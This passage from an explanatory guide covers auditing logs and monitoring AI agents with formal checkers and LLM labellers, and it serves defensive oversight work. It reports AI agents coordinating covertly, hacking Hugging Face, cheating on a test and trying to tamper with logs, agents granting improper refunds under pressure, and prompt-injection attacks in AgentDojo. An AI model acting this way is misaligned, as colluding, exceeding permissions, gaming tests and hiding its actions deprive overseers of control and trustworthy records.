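If a model flags 10% of messages as complaints, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the true share is about 5.9%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both rates from items labelled by both people and the model, and criticises the usual practice of reporting a single figure without a confidence interval. When the model labels poorly, the denominator of the correction (sensitivity + specificity − 1) approaches zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected figures then become unstable, and that comparing two systems may require separate error rates for each.

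That warning matters for R3, which compares two customer groups. Suppose the agent refuses 16% of customers in both groups, but the labeller recognises 95% of refusals in English and 60% in Spanish. The measured rates are 15.2% and 9.6%, so the labeller's errors alone make the agent appear to breach R3. High overall agreement doesn't rule this out. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) constructs an example in which a model's scores agree closely with human scores but favour long answers. The scores show no difference between two versions of a product, but a correction based on a random human-labelled sample shows that the version with shorter answers is better.

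### How errors accumulate

A small error rate per step becomes a large one per trace. If a labeller makes independent errors at 1% of steps, the probability of at least one wrong label in 200 steps is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

To keep this probability below 5%, the labeller could make only about one error in 3,900 steps. A wrong label doesn't always change the verdict, though, and for R1 the effect depends on the type of error:

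| Labelling error | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| Reports a large refund that never happened, with no approval so far | False alarm |
| Overlooks an approval that came before a refund | False alarm |
| Reports an approval that never came, before an unapproved refund | Missed violation |
| Overlooks an unapproved refund | Missed violation |

In long traces, invented facts are much more likely to cause wrong verdicts than overlooked ones. The labeller can overlook an unapproved refund only at the step where it happens, so the chance of missing it this way stays at 1% however long the conversation is. But the labeller can invent an approval at any earlier step, and a single invented approval permanently turns R1 into True. If the labeller's only fault is inventing approvals at 1% of steps, the checker has about a 4% chance of missing a violation at step 4 and an 87% chance of missing the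 same violation at step 200. Similarly, if its only fault is inventing large refunds at that rate, the chance of a false alarm in a 200-step conversation without any refunds is 87%. The version of R1 with a separate formula for each order helps, because an invented approval then affects only one order.

Alamdari and colleagues limit the damage from a wrong label by restarting the monitor with the original formula after every definite verdict, so the label no longer fixes the verdict for the rest of the trace. But R1 as first written doesn't work with these restarts. If the approval comes at step 4 and the refund at step 5, the monitor returns "satisfied" at step 4, restarts, and reports a violation at step 5 because the approval came before the restart. The version with *on record* avoids this because it can never return "satisfied", but an invented approval then stays on the record.

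The company can also let the labeller answer "unsure". The checker then follows both possibilities and gives a definite verdict only if they agree. If the supervisor writes an ambiguous "OK" at step 3, R1 becomes True on one reading and stays R1 on the other. After the refund at step 4, the two readings give "satisfied" and "violated", so the case goes to a person. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025), a research agenda without experiments, points to existing work on monitoring with incomplete information and suggests that language models could help fill in the missing information.

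Real errors are rarely independent. A model that mistakes "I have asked my supervisor" for an approval may do so in every conversation that contains the sentence, and these are the conversations in which R1 matters. Its error rate over all steps may still be well below 1%. The hand-checked sample should therefore include many steps that look like approvals but aren't.

### Judging the whole log or labelling single steps

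Having a language model read the conversation and the rules and report violations would avoid some of these problems. This method, known as LLM-as-a-judge, needs no formula or list of facts. The model can also weigh the whole context, so one misread sentence need not decide the verdict. But it then has to keep track of order and timing itself. Alternatively, the model can label single steps and leave order and timing to a formal checker. Ferrando likewise argues that enforcement must remain formal, with a fallback to ordinary monitoring when a model's suggestions are unreliable.

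Alamdari and colleagues tested the two methods against each other in three simulated environments. In IPC-Trucks, the delivery-planning environment, which comes from the Fifth International Planning Competition, agents deliver 20 packages under 27 rules, for example that one package must arrive before another. In TextWorld, the cooking game, they prepare a meal under four rules. In ScienceWorld, a simulated science lesson, they measure a temperature under five. Several language models acted as the agents, and they sometimes broke the rules even though their instructions included them. The auditors then had to find the violations in the logs:

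- **Judge without examples:** the model gets the log and the rules in English.
- **Judge with examples:** it also gets one to three examples of compliance or violation for each rule.
- **Judge with examples and labels:** it also gets the true facts at every step.
- **Labeller with formal checker:** the model labels each step, and the progression-based monitor with reset derives the violations.

The ground truth came from running the same monitor on rule-based labels, which programs read directly from the game state. The score was the mean F1 over 40 runs. The models, from 2024 and 2025, ranged from the small Qwen 2.5 7B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

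The labeller with formal checker scored highest in all three environments, and even small models used as labellers beat the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges the true facts did not reliably help them, so they had trouble working out how a rule applied to a sequence of events as well as recognising the events.

The labellers themselves had the following accuracy:

| Labelling model | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
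|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The IPC-Trucks column is odd because independent errors at that rate would ruin almost every verdict within a few steps, yet the method still beat the judges. The errors may mostly affect facts that rarely decide a verdict. They probably also have a common cause, such as facts that depend on earlier actions, since the smallest and largest models scored almost the same. A company still should not accept 0.78 accuracy for *approved*.

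The comparison also favours the formal checker in two ways. First, the judges had to handle all the rules and the whole log in one prompt, while the labeller worked step by step, so part of the advantage may come from dividing the work. Second, because the ground truth comes from the monitor, a judge loses points wherever the monitor departs from the English rules. For example, one rule allows a package to go onto a truck at most once. After the second loading, the monitor reports a violation and resets, so it treats a third loading as the first. A judge that reports the third loading follows the English rule but counts as wrong.

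### Distance, number of rules and number of facts

To isolate temporal reasoning, Alamdari and colleagues also generated artificial traces in which each step is a sentence about a random animal, shape, colour and number. The facts are obvious from the text, and everyday knowledge doesn't help predict the next step. The task was to classify whether a complete trace satisfied a rule. Half the traces did, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The simple rule required A to occur and B to occur at some later step. The complex rule was a tree of such sequences with 16 possible paths.

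In one test, the gap between the relevant events ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. On the simple rule, smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 and fell to nearly chance level, while the strongest models stayed accurate. On the complex rule, the smaller models were at chance level and the strongest models became less accurate as the gap grew. The traces got longer as the gap grew, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the gap from the effect of trace length.

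In another test, the model had to judge 1 to 20 rules on the same trace. Accuracy fell as the number of rules rose, again for smaller models on simple rules and for the strongest models on complex ones. The gaps also varied, averaging about 23 steps with one complex rule, 117 with five, 91 with ten and 40 with twenty. Longer gaps could therefore explain a drop in accuracy between one and five rules, but not between five and twenty. Adding more objects to each step, most of them irrelevant to the rule, had a similar effect on accuracy.

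A formal checker with correct labels makes no mistakes on these traces, so the researchers did not run theirs. They also gave the models no tools. A model that can run code could write a short program to check the order of events, and that program would itself be a formal checker.

### Newer judges

No 2026 study appears to have run newer judges and a formal checker on the same logs, so it is unclear how large the checker's advantage still is. The closest evidence is *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which tested judges on 318 simulated contact-centre conversations in healthcare, insurance and air travel. The conversations average 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations. For each turn, the judge has to name the guideline that applies and decide whether the agent broke it.

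Gemini 3 Pro flagged 91% to 95% of the violating turns, depending on the industry, and GPT-5 flagged 78% to 84%. But Gemini 3 Pro got every turn right in only 49% to 57% of conversations, and GPT-5 in 28% to 47%. Errors accumulate for judges too, although more slowly than if they were independent. In healthcare, Gemini 3 Pro would have judged about 30% of conversations entirely correctly if its errors were independent, but it managed 57%, so the errors cluster in certain conversations.

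These violations are harder to detect than usual, because Yang and colleagues kept only those that a language-model judge had missed. They reviewed GPT-5's mistakes by hand and found that in 180 of 256 missed violations, GPT-5 had matched the agent's turn to the wrong guideline or the wrong phase of the procedure. A checker that tracks the current phase might prevent some of these mistakes, but Yang and colleagues did not test one. Other guidelines, such as showing empathy, can't be usefully written as formulas, so only a language-model judge or a human reviewer can check them.

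For R1, a formal checker is still the better choice for labelling, even if newer judges have caught up, because code can read both facts from structured records at almost no cost. R2 depends on reading messages, so the company could run both methods on the same conversations. Where they disagree, at least one is wrong, and a person can settle the case and add it to the hand-checked sample.

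## Auditing stored logs

An audit of stored logs applies a labeller and a checker to conversations that have already taken place. It comes too late to stop the $700 refund. But nobody is waiting for the verdict, so the auditor can use slow labellers, consult people and go through the same records again with a different question. The work goes in this order:

1. Fix the period and the conversations that count.
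2. Test whether the log is complete.
3. Label the steps.
4. Check the requirements on the labelled traces.
5. Have people review the findings.
6. Report the result with its uncertainty.

### The log auditor

Write a trace as p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, where each p is one input-output pair, and let f be the requirement, which gives a verdict on any trace. Alamdari and colleagues define a log auditor as a program that computes

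f′(p₁, …, pₙ) = (f(p₁), f(p₁, p₂), …, f(p₁, …, pₙ)).

A runtime monitor computes f, so running it over the stored trace pair by pair produces this list. Over a 200-step conversation, a monitor that starts from scratch at each new pair reads 20,100 pairs, while one that keeps its leftover formula from one step to the next reads only 200. The company can also test a new live monitor by running it over last quarter's log to see what it would have flagged.

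Each verdict in the list depends only on the steps up to that point. At step 4, for example, this auditor has no more information than a live monitor had. The definition therefore doesn't cover an auditor who uses later steps to judge earlier ones.

### What hindsight adds

A labeller that reads the whole stored log can use later events to label earlier ones. Suppose the agent's last message to a customer is "This has been taken care of." A live labeller has to guess whether that answers her complaint, but the stored log may also contain her reply, three days later, that nobody ever told her what happened to her television. A labeller that reads the whole log must still place each event at the step where it happened. For example, if a supervisor approved a refund only after it was issued, the approval must stay after the refund.

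An auditor can also apply new requirements to old records. If the company discovers in October that some customers received two refunds for one order, it can write a rule against this and run it over the log from July. A live monitor with the same rule could only check refunds from October onward.

Auditing stored logs helps most with requirements such as R2, on which a live monitor never reaches a final verdict. Once the conversation is over, the auditor can use finite-trace semantics to evaluate the same formulas over the recorded steps. On a trace of n steps, "eventually φ" is true at step i if φ is true at some step from i to n, and "always φ" is true at i if φ is true at every step from i to n. On the refund trace, the complaint comes at step 1 and *answered* is false at all six steps, so the verdict on R2 is "violated".

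An auditor who uses progression can read this off the leftover formula. When the record ends, any remaining "eventually" or "until" becomes False, and any remaining "always" or "weak until" becomes True. After step 6, the leftover formula for R2 was "eventually answered, and R2", which becomes "False and True", and so False. In a conversation with no large refund and no approval, R1 stays undecided at every step and becomes True at the end.

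The last step of a log has no successor, so "next" needs a convention there. On the strong reading, "next φ" is false at the last step, and on the weak reading it is true. R2′, the version of R2 with a five-step limit, consists of nested "next" operators, so a customer complaint in the last step violates R2′ on the strong reading but not on the weak one. The company should choose a reading before it sees the results.

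All of this assumes that someone can tell when a conversation is over. The agent closed the case at step 6, but a closed case can reopen if the customer writes again. The company might count a conversation as over after 14 days without a message. That rule would give R2 a kind of deadline, which would need to be justified, as the deadline in R2′ does.

### Fixing the period and the population

Suppose the company audits all 40,000 conversations that customers opened from July to September. Some will still be open when the auditor starts. A conversation stays open as long as the customer keeps writing, and customers who keep writing are often the ones without an answer. An auditor who leaves out the open conversations will therefore tend to undercount violations of R2. It is better to wait until they close or to report them separately as undecided.

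The provider may also have replaced the language model on 20 August. If so, the quarter's logs come from two systems, and a single rate would not accurately describe either one. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a robustness test result holds for a named system under stated conditions and goes out of date when either changes. The auditor should record the model version with each conversation and report results separately for each version.

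The purpose of the audit determines which errors matter most. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that deletes databases. Such deletions are rare, and a person can quickly confirm or dismiss each alarm, so the auditor should focus on not missing any deletions. An auditor who wants to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, or how it relates to another behaviour, has to control both false alarms and misses.

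### Testing the log for completeness

To find refunds missing from the log, the auditor needs a second record that somebody else keeps. For R1, the obvious choice is the payment provider's ledger. Suppose the ledger lists 820 refunds over $500 for the quarter, while the agent's log contains 800. The auditor has to trace the other 20 or count them as undecided. Gaps in message numbers can also reveal missing steps. The company can also send in a few test conversations and check whether they all appear in the log.

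A log can also record an action without enough detail. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, from fidelity, the share of necessary fields that the log keeps for each action. A log that records every payment only as "payment tool called", without the order or the amount, has full coverage of payments but is useless for R1. Nian and colleagues also prove that if a requirement depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, no one can tell from the log whether the requirement was met, however many events it holds. R3 has this problem if the company never recorded which group a customer belongs to.

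Logs are especially likely to omit failed attempts. In an example from the same paper, an agent looks up customer records and sends an email, and the log contains both actions. It omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, that the agent rewrote it, and that a person approved the second version. Without those events, the auditor cannot tell a routine message from an attempt to get around the policy. A log without an approval is also ambiguous, since it may mean that nobody approved or that nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues treat this as an unsolved measurement problem and suggest explicit markers for the beginning and end of each phase. The refund desk could log "approval requested" and, if nobody approves, "request closed without approval". If another program may hold back the agent's actions, the log should contain both the actions the agent proposed and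 those that were carried out.

The auditor also has to know whether anyone could have changed the log afterwards. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels:

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: anyone with access can change entries unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries |
| 2 | Hash-chained: each entry is tied to the one before it |
| 3 | Signed: outsiders can verify the entries without relying on the company's system |

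A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. In a hash-chained log, every entry includes the fingerprint of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks every link after it. Someone who controls the whole log could still recompute all the links, so an outside auditor should want signatures, or at least a copy of the latest fingerprint held by someone else. Signing and chaining add little delay. In one system that Nian and colleagues describe, checking each tool call and writing a signed, chained record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

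A signature shows that a log entry has not changed since the system wrote it, but the entry may have been false from the start. Kekatos and colleagues found that outsiders can falsify the recorded context a rule relies on, and that tying each item to its source restored detection of the attacks they tested.

### Log-keeping under the EU AI Act

An auditor can only review events that are still in the log. The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026,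 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Providers who breach their obligations will then risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, a penalty that Owotogbe and colleagues cite for the Act's robustness requirements. An agent that refunds televisions is probably not a high-risk system, so the company has to set its own retention period, and six months would be too short if its warranties run for two years.

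### Labelling, checking and reviewing

Once the period is fixed and the log has been tested, the auditor runs a labeller with known error rates and passes the labels to the checker. For R1, code can check every large refund in the quarter, but for R2 the auditor may prefer to have people read a sample.

Suppose the code flags 12 of the 800 logged refunds as unapproved, and reviewers check each one. In three cases, the supervisor had approved the refund by phone and noted it in another system, so the log was missing the approval. The other nine are real violations, including the refund for the $700 television.

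Reviewers should expect to find faults in the rules as well as in the agent. Kirgis and colleagues examined logs from τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles a simulated customer's requests to an airline and a policy document says what the agent may do. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which stronger models did worse, and then had language models and people review the logs. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline's policy; in eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous; and in eight, the database or the grading was wrong. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent got right in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. If a company's policy contradicted itself, its log would similarly show capable agents apparently breaking a rule again and again.

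Reading the logs also revealed behaviour that the scores did not show. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent for an exception to the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Both models are now old, but the finding still shows why reviewers at a refund desk should read some conversations that the checker did not flag, since they may find a problem that no written requirement covers.

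### Reporting the result with its uncertainty

The R1 check covered every logged refund, so it has no sampling error. The uncertainty comes from the 20 refunds missing from the log, which may or may not have had approvals. Assuming no labelling errors, the auditor can report that between 9 and 29 of the 820 large refunds (1.1% to 3.5%) broke R1.

For R2, suppose that reviewers read 3,000 of the 40,000 conversations, drawn at random, and find no unanswered complaint. This doesn't mean that there are none. If the true share of violations is p, the probability that n independent traces contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

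(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%.

If the true rate were above about 0.1%, a sample of this size would have contained at least one violation more than 95% of the time, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below that. When a sample of n conversations contains no violations, this upper limit is approximately 3/n. Over the whole quarter, 0.1% would be 40 conversations. The auditor already knows of one violation, because the agent never answered the complaint about the television, but the sample had only a 7.5% chance of including that conversation. If the sample had contained one violation, the upper limit would have been about 0.16%.

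The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they recognise only a share s, the limit rises to 3/(n × s). Mohl and colleagues did this kind of calculation for their scans of agent transcripts. To rule out a violation rate of 5% or more after finding nothing, they needed about 75 transcripts if human graders caught 80% of violations, and about 120 if an automated scanner caught 50%. The formula gives the same numbers. Ruling out smaller rates requires much larger samples. With the same scanner, finding no violations in 3,000 conversations would only put the rate below 0.2%.

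The auditor must also choose the right denominator. If only one conversation in five contains a complaint, the 3,000 conversations include about 600 complaints, and the limit on the share of complaints that go unanswered is 3/600, or 0.5%. This figure matters more to a customer with a complaint than the limit for all conversations, which is 0.1%.

Clustering can make a large sample much less informative than it looks. Instead of drawing from the whole quarter, the auditor might pick 30 days at random and read 100 conversations from each. Violations often come in batches, for instance when a server fails or someone changes the agent's instructions for a day. If every conversation on a bad day is a violation and none on a good day, the auditor has really checked 30 days, and the limit is about 10%. Usually the conversations within a day are only somewhat alike. Survey statisticians then divide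 the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of conversations per cluster and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.05, the 3,000 conversations are worth about 500 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 0.6%. Drawing conversations at random from the whole quarter avoids this problem for a statement about that quarter. It does not license a forecast for the next one, in which a single new fault could affect thousands of conversations. Nor does the 95% apply if the auditor repeats the check every week until something turns up.

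Selective logging can cause a larger error than sampling does, and a larger sample doesn't correct it. Suppose the software saves a conversation only when it ends normally, and 1% of conversations end in a crash. Those customers probably never got an answer. Even if 3,000 logged conversations contain no violations, the true violation rate could be as high as about 1.1%, with 1 percentage point from the missing conversations and about 0.1 from sampling error. A report should therefore state the share of missing conversations next to the confidence limit.

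### A replay of recorded agent runs

Kekatos and colleagues audited logs that other people had made for other purposes. They wrote five rules like R1, each forbidding one type of risky action without an earlier approval: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and operating or reconfiguring devices. A script labelled each recorded tool call by searching the tool's name for keywords. MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic with variables and time limits, then checked the logs against the rules.

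In AgentDojo, agents carry out office, travel, banking and messaging tasks on data containing planted instructions meant to divert them. The rules fired on 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) against GPT-4o, a model from 2024. But they also fired on 36 of 123 AgentDojo runs without any attack (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22% to 38%). STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful action. The rules fired on the harmful action in 347 of these chains (71.8%). On R-Judge, where the harm often lies in the wording of a message, they fired on only 23.6% of the unsafe records and on 16.3% of the safe ones.

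Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple keyword filter would have given the same verdicts, because these recordings contain hardly any approvals. They recommend using the five rules to choose cases for human review, not to block actions. Even this recommendation may be optimistic for an ordinary business. If 40 of the refund company's 40,000 conversations contained a violation, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the rules would flag about 28 of the 40 along with about 11,700 harmless conversations.

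A rule that uses more of the record does better. In the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced "no transfer without approval" with a rule that flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared in the account's earlier data. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of the harmless runs, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 harmless banking runs with this model, but false alarms fell with 20 of 22 models and rose with none.

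They also recorded when the first alarm came, which indicates how much a live monitor could have prevented:

| Recorded runs | Before the final harmful step | Only at that step | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 52.4% | 17.7% | 29.9% |
| STAC chains | 11.8% | 61.5% | 26.7% |

Early alarms in AgentDojo had a median lead of one tool call. The STAC row sums to slightly more than the 71.8% detection rate because seven chains triggered an alarm only before the harmful action. The early alarms call for some caution because every AgentDojo run includes an ordinary task for the user, and an alarm about an email the user asked for also counts as an early warning.

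The first version of the results contained a labelling bug. The script treated any tool whose name contained "ack", short for "acknowledge", as an approval, and "ack" is also part of "Slack". It therefore counted 595 calls that added people to a Slack workspace or removed them as approvals, and each one suppressed every later rule in its run. Fixing this bug raised detection in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. The keyword "transaction" caused the opposite error, making harmless look-ups of past payments count as payments. Correcting both mistakes raised overall detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the false alarm rate from 31.7% to 29.3%.

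The labels assigned to tools affected the results far more than the choice of formal checker did. On STAC, MonPoly, the unrelated monitor DejaVu, the researchers' own program and a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof of correctness all flagged exactly the same 347 chains, so the checker did not cause the errors. With three other reasonable ways of sorting tools into types, AgentDojo detection ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and false alarms from 26.0% to 43.9%. Auditors should also test alternative labels and report the range of results.

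To make future logs more useful, Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event:

- **When and who:** timestamp, actor, session identifier.
- **What:** tool, action, object, recipient.
- **On what basis:** source of the information, approval identifier, and trust domain, which marks how far the log can rely on that source.
- **With what effect:** state before, state after.

An auditor could use the approval identifier and the object to check the per-order version of R1. The list has no separate field for the amount, so the refund company should add one. Otherwise, an approval for $70 will still count as approval for a $700 refund.

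A log field is useful only if the event it records happens. In AgentDojo, the agent gets one message from the user and then works alone, so nobody can approve anything. In τ-bench, the agent talks with a simulated customer and must ask before it changes a booking or an order. Of 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs, 52.5% contained explicit permission before the change. The refund desk resembles τ-bench in this respect, so its log should support R1 much better than the attack collections did.

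### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account of the agents' part in the hack. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote it with a contractor from Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

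Investigators used the records to reconstruct the incident in detail. *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* (Shivam) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators identified the agent that set up the main board and, in a sample of 30 runs, traced the tasks of nine agents back to a single coordinator. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours and later tried to tamper with logs.

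An auditor who checked each agent's trace separately would have missed most of this, because the coordination only becomes visible when comparing the traces. The agents' runs were also not independent samples, so a count of 1,200 runs would greatly overstate the evidence about a single agent working alone. No one organisation held the whole record. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions between 9 and 13 July from its own logs and from agent logs it recovered from an outside machine.

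Shivam writes that agents began leaving notes for one another during training runs in May, and that some had found a way onto the internet by the end of that month. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents hacked for two months before anyone realised what they were doing. METR published its report on 26 August. Enough evidence from May survived for OpenAI to find it later, so the delay in discovering the hacking was at least partly because nobody had checked the records for messages between agents.

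The outside investigation was also narrow. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July, according to METR's opening statement, which the blog beSpacific reposted in 2026. According to the same statement, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set the terms and scope. OpenAI's own report covers the full two months in less depth. Readers have to trust the choice of week, because an audit cannot reveal what happened outside its period.

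The investigators used language models to analyse the records because there were too many for people to read. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that these models, which were similar to the ones under investigation, were "very credulous" and often accepted the agents' own reasoning. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which makes it hard for people to verify the oversight itself. An auditor can reduce the problem by giving the reviewing model the agent's actions without its explanations, and by having people check a sample of the cases the model cleared as well as those it flagged.

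Before its report came out, METR had already called on companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants independent researchers to conduct or at least review these investigations, and to establish what drove the agents to misbehave and how training and deployment produced those motives. Explaining how the motives arose would require the developer's training records as well as a log of inputs and outputs.

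## Monitoring a running system

A runtime monitor makes the same check as a log auditor, but while the agent is still working. To avoid rereading the whole conversation at every step, it keeps a small state containing whatever the requirement still needs to know about the past. Three states are enough for R1:

| Current state | Facts at the new step | Next state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | neither | Waiting | undecided |
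| Waiting | *approved*, with or without *refund* | Approved | satisfied |
| Waiting | *refund* only | Broken | violated |
| Approved | any | Approved | satisfied |
| Broken | any | Broken | violated |

On the refund trace, the monitor stays in Waiting for three steps and moves to Broken at step 4. The monitor is an automaton with finitely many states and a fixed output for each, which Bollig calls by its standard name, a "Moore machine".

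### Automaton or leftover formula

A monitor that uses progression goes through the same states as the automaton, but each state is a leftover formula. The formula is R1 while the monitor waits, True after an approval and False after an unapproved refund. Progression works out each state when the conversation reaches it, whereas a compiler works out every state of an automaton before the first conversation.

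An automaton is faster than progression because each step takes one table look-up instead of a round of rewriting and simplifying. The automaton for R2′, which requires an answer within five steps, has seven states: one for no open complaint, five for the steps left to answer the oldest complaint, and one for a violation. If a customer complains at every step, progression may carry five overlapping deadlines at once, unless its simplifier detects that meeting the earliest deadline meets them all. The difference rarely matters for a language-model system, since one call to a language-model labeller takes far longer than either method.

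The leftover formula is easier to read than an automaton's "state 4", which means nothing unless somebody has named the states. The monitor that Alamdari and colleagues built also returns a witness, a list of the steps that changed the formula, with the input, output and facts at each. For R1 on the refund trace, the witness lists only the payment at step 4. It omits the three earlier steps without an approval because they left the formula unchanged, so a supervisor who wants to confirm that nobody approved the refund still has to open the log.

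Progression also makes adding requirements easier, but only compared with using a single automaton for all of them. If thirty requirements each need three states, the combined automaton could need 3³⁰ states, or about 200 trillion. A company that runs a separate small automaton for each requirement avoids this problem and can add a requirement without changing the other automata.

With either method, if the company adds a requirement in the middle of a conversation, the monitor will not have applied it to the earlier steps. Suppose the supervisor approves the refund at step 4 and R1 goes live at step 5. A refund at step 6 then looks like a violation because the monitor has not taken the approval into account. The monitor should first run the new requirement over the stored part of every open conversation, and the labeller may have to reread those steps to extract facts that it had no reason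 to extract before.

### Stopping at the first violation or resetting

Once the monitor reaches Broken it stays there, so the agent could make five more unapproved refunds without changing the verdict. This is fine if the company ends the conversation at the first violation, but otherwise the company will probably want to know about the later refunds. That is another reason to reset the monitor after each definite verdict, as Alamdari and colleagues do.

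If a monitor is never reset, a verdict of "violated" means that the conversation as a whole can no longer meet the requirement. After a reset, verdicts cover only the steps since then, so "undecided" doesn't rule out an earlier violation.

The counts also differ. If nine conversations contain one violation each and a tenth contains 41, a monitor that stops at the first violation in each conversation will report 10, while one that resets after each violation may report 50. A monitor that resets can also count one lasting fault many times. If a requirement forbids card numbers in the case file and the agent leaves one there for 30 steps, the monitor reports 30 violations.

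Resetting the monitor can also hide violations. Suppose complaints arrive at steps 1 and 4, so R2′ requires answers by steps 6 and 9 respectively. If the agent answers neither, the monitor reports a violation at step 6 and restarts, which deletes the step 9 deadline, so it counts one violation instead of two. Using a separate copy of R2′ for each complaint would solve this.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, describes AgenticRV, a program that connects different kinds of monitors to the same agent. Ferrando warns against resetting a monitor as a general repair, because a reset can delete an approval, or the withdrawal of one, on which later requests depend. The alternative is to judge each request separately, using the relevant history. The monitor can then reject one refund, keep the earlier approvals and allow the next valid refund, while another monitor keeps the permanent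 record of the violation. The version of R1 with *on record* already judges requests this way.

### Checking before or after release

A monitor can check an output before it takes effect or just afterwards. Checking beforehand means holding every output, including harmless ones, until the check is finished. Checking afterwards doesn't delay the customer, but a mistaken $700 refund will already have been paid by the time the monitor flags it. The refund company could use both methods, holding payment calls, which are rare and expensive to get wrong, and checking ordinary messages after sending them.

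Ferrando points out that some connections report a request before it runs but cannot hold it from running. A company buying a monitoring product should therefore ask whether the product holds the action or only receives early notice of it.

Holding an output for a formal check takes very little time. In Ferrando's measurements, a guarded tool call took an average of 0.30 milliseconds with no monitor, 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight. The monitors in this test answered immediately, so the figures cover only the time spent passing events. The test also excluded monitors on other machines and many simultaneous conversations. A language-model labeller would usually add a second or more to every output it checks, which a customer might accept for a refund but not for each sentence of a chat.

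### Detection delay

Detection delay is the time, or the number of steps, between a violation and the monitor's report of it. It includes the time needed to send the event to the monitor, label it and compute the verdict. For R1, the formula itself adds no delay, because the trace violates R1 at the step where the money leaves.

How much a delay matters depends on whether anyone can still undo the action. Suppose the payment provider lets the company cancel a refund for 30 minutes. An alarm after 20 minutes is nearly as good as one after 2 seconds, provided someone acts on it immediately, but an alarm after 40 minutes comes too late to cancel the refund.

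If refunds are final, an alarm raised after the payment can't recover the $700, but it can prevent more bad refunds. Suppose a faulty update makes the agent pay out $700 without approval once a minute. An alarm within the first minute limits the loss to one refund. After an hour the company has lost about $42,000, and if it only checks its logs once a day, it could lose about $1 million before it notices.

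Sometimes a monitor is certain to detect an error eventually, but the delay has no upper limit. In an example from Bollig's notes, a system may suffer an error that the observer cannot see. The system later produces a visible signal that occurs only after an error, but this can take any number of steps. The refund desk would have this problem if its monitor could not see payments and had to wait for customers to mention the money. In another of Bollig's examples, the system looks the same with and without the error, so no observer can ever detect it. The refund desk would be in that position if customers never mentioned the money. In both cases, the remedy is to connect the monitor to the payment tool.

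### Missing, late and filtered events

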